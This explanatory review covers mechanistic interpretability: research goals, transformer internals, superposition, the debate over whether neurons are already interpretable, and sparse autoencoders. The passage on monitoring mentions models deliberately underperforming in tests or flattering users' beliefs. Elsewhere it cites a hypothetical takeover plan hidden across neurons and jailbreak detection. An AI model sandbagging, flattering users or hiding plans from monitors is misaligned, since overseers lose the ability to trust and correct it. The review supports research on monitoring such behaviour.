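# Goals of mechanistic interpretability research and how model properties shape them

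## What do researchers want to learn from the inside of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, image generators and many scientific tools. Researchers try to work out which internal steps a trained network, most often a language model, uses to turn an input into an output. Some do this to make AI systems safer, some to build better ones, and some out of curiosity about how they work. The field got its name around 2020, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its questions back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others studied how a network can spread one concept over many units.

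Researchers have something to discover inside a neural network because nobody wrote the program it runs. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the layout of the chain, the training data and the rule for adjusting the weights. Training then repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better outputs. This produces a model that can translate or write code, but no explanation of how it does so. Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic.

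*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which a network solved a problem differently from how a person would. A small transformer that learned clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) used a Fourier transform, which amounts to treating numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Some image models recognise elephants by the texture of the hide more than by the shape. Others have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which a test made up of fishermen's photographs would not reveal.

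### The parts of a transformer

Most recent work concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token in a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The layers come one after another (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each contains two kinds of component.

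Attention heads move information between token positions. At the last token of the prompt, for example, a head can bring in information from the position of "France". If x_j stands for the residual stream at position j, a head adds the following to the stream at position i:

output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

A_ij is the share that position j contributes to position i, and in ordinary language models j can only be the current position or an earlier one. W_V and W_O are tables of weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the A terms determine where information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what the head reads there and how it writes it, so researchers can study the two separately.

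The other kind of machinery is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron's value then sets how much of a fixed pattern the layer adds back to the stream. "Neuron" can also refer to any single number inside a network; *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) focuses on the MLP units because earlier studies had found interpretable features there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities, which should be highest for "Paris".

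A network's weights are fixed once training ends, while its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with every prompt. The residual stream and neuron values are activations.

Much of the field's work involves looking for directions in those activations that correspond to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations. A dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, measures how strongly that pattern is present. Suppose the stream held only two numbers and the direction for French were (0.6, 0.8). A token with the activation (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the feature is strongly present. A token with the activation (4, −3) scores 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the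 feature is absent, even though the first number is higher than before. Adding the direction to the second activation gives (4.6, −2.2), which scores 1. Researchers use this kind of addition in steering, where they add a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour.

Because every layer shares the stream, researchers can find a direction at one layer and look for it throughout the model, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) does. They can also split the score for "Paris" into one contribution from each part of the network (setting aside a rescaling step that complicates the sum). This works because the final stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the heads and MLPs added, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The split counts only what each part adds directly to the score,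 so it can understate the importance of a head that matters mainly because a later layer uses what the head wrote.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry messages from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions to an equal number of neurons in later layers. One suspected consequence is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

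### The question that sets the field apart

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Under this definition, even a partial account of one mechanism counts as understanding if someone can use it, but an elegant description that supports neither prediction nor intervention does not.

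Interpretability research has three threads. The earliest builds models that people can follow from the outset, such as decision trees and linear models. With the rise of large networks, many researchers turned to explaining why a model made a particular decision. Attribution methods do this by scoring the inputs, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. Mechanistic interpretability emerged later, when models began to generalise more widely, and studies how a model solves a whole class of problems.

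In the prompt about France, an attribution method can establish that the word "France" mattered to the answer "Paris". A mechanistic study would investigate what procedure the model follows for capitals in general, and whether it uses the same procedure for Mongolia. Looking for a general procedure assumes that one exists. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis in deep learning. If a model instead held a separate entry for every country, the answer would be a long list of those entries.

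Researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. The strictest requires a causal account of what happens between input and output, and a looser one covers any inspection of a model's internals. The other two refer to people more than to methods, one to the community that formed around Olah's work and the other to interpretability research as a whole. Olah coined the term to distinguish his work from pixel-highlighting methods, which were then losing credibility. Barez and colleagues favor the strict use and ask for both the study of internals and interventions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, go further and describe the goal as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. The field is divided over that goal. The definition by Sharkey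 and colleagues has the advantage of tying the term to what people want to do with the result.

### What would count as success

Sharkey and colleagues list five practical goals for this research: monitoring models, controlling them, predicting what they will do, designing better ones and extracting knowledge from them.

Monitoring means checking a model's internal activity for signs of dangerous behaviour, either before release or during use. Developers now rely mostly on outputs, which can mislead because a model might underperform on purpose in a test or tailor its answers to what the user already believes. A good monitor catches bad cases whose outputs look harmless and raises few false alarms, even on kinds of input that its makers did not try. It can do this without explaining much about the model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a crude detector might confuse a mechanism that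 causes deception with a feature that recognises deception in a text, but would still be useful because it would flag both. They also suspect that the field has a comparative advantage in monitoring and auditing, because most of machine learning already works on changing models' outputs and hardly anyone else studies what happens inside.

Amodei proposes a more ambitious version, a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bets that a true "MRI for AI" will arrive within five to ten years, which suggests that the 2027 goal was a lower bar. It is hard to judge how much lower, because "reliably" and "most" are vague.

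Control is the ability to change one behaviour without changing the others. It covers steering, making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and rewriting a particular fact. The change has to hold however a user phrases the request, and the method should do at least as well as ordinary further training, which requires no insight into the model. Matching ordinary training has been difficult. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that interpretability methods which make a model forget by altering its activations were not yet competitive. They expect editing a capability to be harder than deleting one.

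When the goal is prediction, researchers succeed if forecasts they make in advance come true on inputs unlike any in the study. Barez and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Knowledge of the model's internals might make it possible to show the latter. The most ambitious aim is to establish that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. A weaker aim is to rule out one topic, such as bioweapons, after searching all of the model's components. The most rigorous approach is mathematical proof. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, but even that took great effort. Researchers also want to predict which abilities will appear during training, and when.

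Designing better models is the least discussed of the five goals and the easiest to evaluate. Engineers can make a model faster if they know which computations it can skip without changing its answer, and knowing how it processes particular examples can help them choose training data. The research has succeeded if the resulting model is cheaper or better than the one they would have built without this knowledge.

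Some researchers want to extract knowledge from a network, using it to study something other than the network itself. A network that predicts protein structures better than any hand-made tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists have yet to write down. The research succeeds if a person learns something new from the network and can confirm it by other means. Researchers have tried this in chess by extracting concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters.

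Scientific understanding is also an aim in itself. Barez and colleagues liken it to curiosity about the brain, except that researchers can measure and experiment on all of an artificial network's internal states. The discovery that a network used Fourier transforms to do clock arithmetic is one of the field's best-known results, even though nobody needed a new way of doing clock arithmetic. Success is harder to define without an application. A reasonable standard is that an explanation should correctly predict what happens when someone alters the mechanism. Ideally, it should also hold for other networks, as one would expect if the universality hypothesis is true.

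What researchers need to understand varies widely with the aim. To monitor a model for one kind of behaviour, they may need to understand only a few components on a narrow range of inputs. To prove a model safe, they would need to understand it over its whole range of tasks. To forecast new abilities, they would need to understand how mechanisms change during training, which they cannot learn from the finished model alone.

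Krishnan, whom Sharkey and colleagues cite, challenges all of these goals by arguing that someone who wants a fair or safe system need not want an interpretable one. On this view, researchers narrow their search for no good reason when they treat interpretability as the problem rather than as one possible solution. The argument has some force, because Sharkey and colleagues report that by 2025 the field had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. Barez and colleagues likewise call it a largely untested assumption that mechanistic understanding will lead to safer systems. The fair response is to compare every interpretability method with the best alternative that ignores the model's internals, which researchers have often failed to do.

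### From numbers to an explanation

Most published work in the field reports progress on something other than these aims. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a network, into three steps: decomposing the object into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A catalogue of a model's features comes from the first two steps. It may be a remarkable achievement without improving researchers' ability to monitor or control the model. Amodei asks "So what?" about an imagined case in which researchers know every concept in a model and every circuit, meaning the subset of parts and connections that carries out a given task.

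Researchers who decompose a network have to choose its parts, because the architecture does not determine them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses individual attention heads and whole MLPs, but notes that one could equally split an MLP into neurons or merge the heads of a layer. Heads, neurons and layers are convenient because they appear in the code. Researchers still have to test whether they are also units of meaning, since both neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

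To describe what part of a network does, researchers usually collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. But people find patterns readily. In an experiment on BERT, an early language model, human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset the examples came from. People can find plausible descriptions even for directions picked arbitrarily.

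Researchers therefore need to validate their descriptions, a step that Sharkey and colleagues say the field has too often skipped. They can check whether a description predicts how active a part will be on new inputs, or what will go wrong after ablation (removing the part from the computation to see what is lost). A more demanding test is to rebuild the part by hand. One team replaced the curve detectors of an image network with simple versions based on its own explanation of how they worked. Researchers can also try their tools on small networks in which they planted the algorithm themselves, so that they know the right answer.

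Instead of taking the network apart and asking what each piece does, a researcher can start with a known concept, such as deception, and look for where the network represents it. This takes less work and suits researchers who already know what they are worried about. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. The researcher needs labelled examples of the concept, and will find only what they set out to find. Starting from the components can turn up things no one was looking for, such as the Fourier transforms, but the researcher then has to interpret parts that may not correspond to any human concept.

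### Correlation and cause

If a probe can predict with high accuracy from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, that is correlational evidence that the activations contain this information. But the model may not use it, or the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. Because the activations consist of thousands of numbers, chance correlations are a real risk.

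Researchers get causal evidence by intervening on a model. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure the effect on the output. For example, they run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of France is", but replace the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the activation at that place helps determine which capital the model names. The experiment only tests the effect of what differs between the prompts. Both prompts call for a city, so it can't show why the model names a city at all.

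Researchers often use the two kinds of evidence in sequence. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic once someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Causal evidence also has limits. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an ablation with no visible effect does not prove that the removed part had no role. A confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control either, because an intervention that works in one setting can fail in another.

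That last difficulty comes from how training builds up a network. More broadly, a model's properties determine which research goals are achievable and which methods suit them. If concepts are spread over many neurons, a list of what each neuron does will not support the claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability. If computation is redundant, removing a single part is a poor way to control behaviour or test an explanation. When abilities appear during training, studying the finished model is too late to forecast them. And when capable models do not write down all of their reasoning, a monitor that reads only the text will miss some important reasoning.

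*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a serious alternative to the claim that model properties shape research goals. It questions whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which of them is the real level, and the paper argues that the best way to divide up a network similarly depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. On that view, the aim comes first and the model's structure matters less. The two views are partly compatible, since a researcher may choose an aim and then find that the network allows only some ways of reaching it. They differ on what to expect after a method works poorly. If model properties matter as claimed, the method should also do poorly on other models with the same property, and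 a method designed around that property should do better. The claim is wrong if simple tools that ignore these properties do just as well.

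## How do networks store concepts, and why not one per neuron?

The simplest way to catalogue a network's parts is to label each neuron by the inputs that make it fire most strongly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies, from 2012 onwards, in which individual neurons closely matched recognisable concepts. If every neuron did so, researchers could check a model for a dangerous concept by looking it up in a list of neuron labels.

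Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, made it hard to interpret networks one neuron at a time. In the most famous example, Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. When Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

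A neuron can respond to two unrelated concepts even when the network distinguishes them perfectly. In a distributed representation, the network encodes each concept as a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Suppose a network has two neurons, and a cat sets them to (1, 1) while a car sets them to (1, −1). The first neuron fires for both, but a dot product with the pattern (1, 1) gives 2 for the cat and 0 for the car, so later layers can easily distinguish them.

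The linear representation hypothesis extends this example to networks in general, holding that they represent concepts as directions in their activations. These directions need not line up with single neurons. With two concepts and two neurons, this would be a minor problem, because a researcher who finds how the directions are rotated relative to the neurons can undo the rotation. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

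### Three features in two dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can cope with interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that gave the idea its standard form. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present. W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the features that are present, which gives the compressed version. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of the compressed version with each feature's direction, which estimates how strongly that feature was present. The network can also adjust b, a constant for each feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

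With three features and two dimensions, the network can space the feature directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. Let b be zero. If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0, 0) and the dot products are (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), the same as x. The network can therefore represent three features in two dimensions without any loss, as long as only one is present at a time.

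The arrangement fails when two features are present together. For the input (1, 1, 0), each of the first two features contributes 1 to its own total and −0.5 to the other's, so the dot products are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with both features at half their strength. If all three are present, the contributions cancel and the output is (0, 0, 0), the same as for an empty input.

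Whether the extra feature is worth these errors depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each one is present with probability p, independently of the others, and take the error to be the sum of the squared differences between input and output. The 120-degree arrangement has an error of 0.5 when two features coincide and 3 when all three do, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gives two features a dimension each and drops the third, always guessing its average value, the average error is p − p². When each feature is present 1 percent of the time, the error with superposition is about 65 times smaller. The two options break even when p is one third, and above that the network does better to drop a feature. The exact threshold is particular to this example, but for rare features in general, the benefit of storing one more grows in proportion to p, while the error from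 collisions grows with p².

More crowded arrangements need the constant b. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts sharing two neurons. If their directions are 72 degrees apart, neighbours have a positive dot product of about 0.31, which ReLU doesn't remove. But if the network makes the directions about 20 percent longer and sets b to −0.45, it outputs a concept that appears alone at full strength and its neighbours as zero. Concepts that appear together can still cause a stranger kind of mistake. If the directions for "dog" and "heart" lie on either side of the one for "apple", an input with a dog and a heart produces "apple" and neither of the other two.

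Real text seems to suit superposition because most concepts are absent from most sentences. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so any two features need to interfere only slightly. But Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks a predefined set of features, and nobody has such a set for a language model. Their experiments show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but they don't show whether superposition is why a particular neuron in a large model fires for unrelated things.

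If superposition is the reason a neuron responds to several unrelated features, researchers can learn little from its particular mixture. The features would share a neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked equally well. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that researchers have to unfold before they can study anything. They usually try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

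### Concepts that need more than one direction

Both the toy model and the dictionary are built on the assumption that a concept is a single direction. There is decent evidence that this holds for many concepts. Steering would hardly work otherwise, and directions seem to keep their meaning across layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. We would expect this if later layers respond to directions in the stream, but it does not show that every concept is a single direction.

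The days of the week are the best-known exception. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent them as points on a circle. A single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends of a line, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so adding three days means turning by three sevenths. The small transformer that learned clock arithmetic used the same geometry.

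A circle takes up two dimensions, so two directions can describe it, but neither means anything alone. The value along the first direction is high for Monday, fairly high for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the middle of the week, a pattern that people would hardly name as a concept. A researcher who insists on one meaning per direction would therefore get several puzzling fragments and could miss that they belong together.

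Some recent work treats circles as one case of a concept manifold, a curve or curved surface in activation space along which related ideas lie. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability startup Goodfire, says this generalises the linear representation hypothesis rather than rejecting it. That seems fair, since a straight line is the simplest kind of curve. But the generalisation makes the hypothesis less useful in practice, because researchers no longer know in advance what shape to look for.

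### The argument that networks are already clean

Balsam's colleague Cammarata raises a more basic objection in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the evidence for superposition was poor from the start. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper on the cat-and-car neuron and believed in superposition until recently.

He begins with the famous cat-and-car neuron. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening an image grid he had seen hundreds of times and asking, for once, what single thing the neuron might be detecting. He concluded that it was a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car have in common. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds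 that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool tables support the new label, because the cat-and-car label gives no reason to expect them. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

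Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature whose connections spread out into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

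His most informative experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron had made sense. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smaller versions should mix more unrelated things. Instead, he found that they covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. The experiment properly tests the two theories against each other, but it covers only one family of image models and depends on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

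He proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron gains new triggers related to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". The two triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but following its training shows why they go together.

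Cammarata's team did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, so the team counted each sign, or "pole", separately. They estimate that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and this figure drew the most attention. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata warns in a footnote that the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, until the team noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it only covered the preceding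 text.

### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection is serious because an inventive person can find a description that unites almost any two things, and only a history connects "iy" and "do it yourself". That history explains why they share a neuron, but nobody could have predicted the second trigger from the first, which is a real limitation for a monitor that has to work on unfamiliar inputs.

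The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent also exaggerates the progress, as thezvi points out, because the two figures measure different things. The 1.7 percent figure referred to GPT-2 XL, and a recount of that model gives a better comparison. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata has now examined a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons using modern AI tools and judges that about 70 percent have one main meaning. The network has not changed since 2023, so the increase comes entirely from better tools and a different standard, though how much comes from each is unclear.

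Asking what a neuron does in the network avoids the argument over words. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, did this in the technical companion to his essay, published on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then sorted its activity into "modes" by function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

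They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions on new text. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly lenient, since random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they simulated the neuron's value token by token and replaced the real values in the model with the simulated ones. When the neuron was firing strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it. So the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do at their most active, but miss a meaningful part.

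Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. If an MLP neuron served two unrelated purposes, one would expect the fixed pattern it adds to reflect both. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John". It looks polysemantic because it fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

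Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so the model stores facts in a distributed way. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A representation can therefore be distributed and still be readable neuron by neuron, which we would not expect under strong superposition.

### How many neurons matter at once?

A network whose neurons all had clear labels could still be hard to understand if too many of them mattered to each answer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly active 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that relatively few of these neurons matter much to each prediction.

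That result comes from one model. In a post titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) checked how far it generalises, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of dense models, which have no router, though in one family it rose only by a factor of 1.4.

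inneratom-ai raises two further doubts about the original measurement. First, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is always switched on. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. Second, neurons in experts may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on the model from Goodfire's paper, nor tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one job. These results cast more doubt on how easily a whole answer can be explained than on Cammarata's labels, because a neuron can have a single clear job and still be one of 286,000 that a model needs for the next word.

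### What this does to the field's aims

If superposition holds, researchers must find the right units before they can pursue almost any other goal. They cannot list a model's concepts, trace how it combines them or show that one is missing while the parts they study are arbitrary mixtures. They can still train a probe for a concept they already have in mind. This reasoning led much of the field to spend years on dictionaries of directions. If Cammarata is right, much of that work was avoidable, and researchers can experiment directly on the network.

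Good evidence independent of Goodfire supports the modest version of his claim, that neurons are one useful tool among others. Months before his essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result given that neurons need no training or labels, and it provides an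 easily computed baseline that dictionaries should beat.

The ambitious version of this idea is that legible neurons might be most of what researchers need to understand a whole network. Cammarata himself calls this highly speculative. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but returns to the field's original goal of anticipating harmful behaviour in untested situations.

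The disagreement is largely about whether combinations of neurons make a network harder or easier to understand. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. Cammarata expects each neuron researchers understand to narrow down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so the whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part. Nobody has yet understood enough of a large model to tell which of them is right.

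## Can a network be split into parts that each mean one thing?

Researchers who decompose a network want parts that each do one recognisable thing and together account for everything the network does. Cammarata hopes neurons will turn out to be such parts, but since 2023 much of the field has used sparse autoencoders to look for these parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a list of activations x from a few directions in two stages:

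f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations x for each entry in a dictionary and sets negative sums to zero. The results form a list f, with one number per entry, which is often many times longer than x. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction (a column of W_dec) by its number in f and adds up the results. Researchers often call an entry a latent, a term that leaves open whether the entry matches a feature the model uses.

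Training needs no labels. It adjusts both stages to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the numbers in f, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of latents at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and reducing the numbers in f.

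The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose an activation is 3 units of one dictionary direction and λ is 1. If the encoder outputs 3, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 3. If it outputs 2.5, the squared error is 0.25 and the loss falls to 2.75, so training pushes the encoder to underestimate the feature. A feature with a strength of 0.4 disappears entirely, because leaving it out adds 0.16 to the loss, while representing it exactly adds 0.4. Many later designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. This removes the underestimate, but weak features still tend to drop out.

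The penalty can also change what the latents mean. Suppose two perpendicular directions represent French and legal text, and a French contract has the activation (4, 3). With one latent for each feature, the penalty is 4 + 3 = 7. A third latent pointing along (0.8, 0.6) could reconstruct the same activation alone with a strength of 5, reducing the penalty to 5. If French contracts are common enough in the training data, a dictionary with spare latents will tend to learn one for them, even if the model represents language and genre only separately.

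Feature splitting occurs when several narrow latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. A related problem, absorption, is harder to notice. A latent may respond to French almost everywhere but stay at zero on French contracts, because a separate latent for those contracts already covers the French part. Anyone who used the first latent to detect French would miss the contracts without any warning. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues reported gaps like this in latents for words that begin with a particular letter.

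### What the dictionaries contained, and what they left out

The early results were still impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. The median latent scored 12 on the 14-point rubric, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

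The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the team held it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code. The largest dictionary was still incomplete. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

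Researchers often measure what a dictionary leaves out by running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a test on one layer of GPT-4. With a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

Dictionaries also depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights, and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30 percent of their latents. The rest may still be real features, since each run could be sampling from a larger pool, but then no single dictionary is complete. The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported getting readable latents even from transformers with random,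 untrained weights. Being able to name a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept.

### Tests against simple probes

Researchers could accept these flaws if dictionaries helped with a practical task. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected dictionaries to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so.

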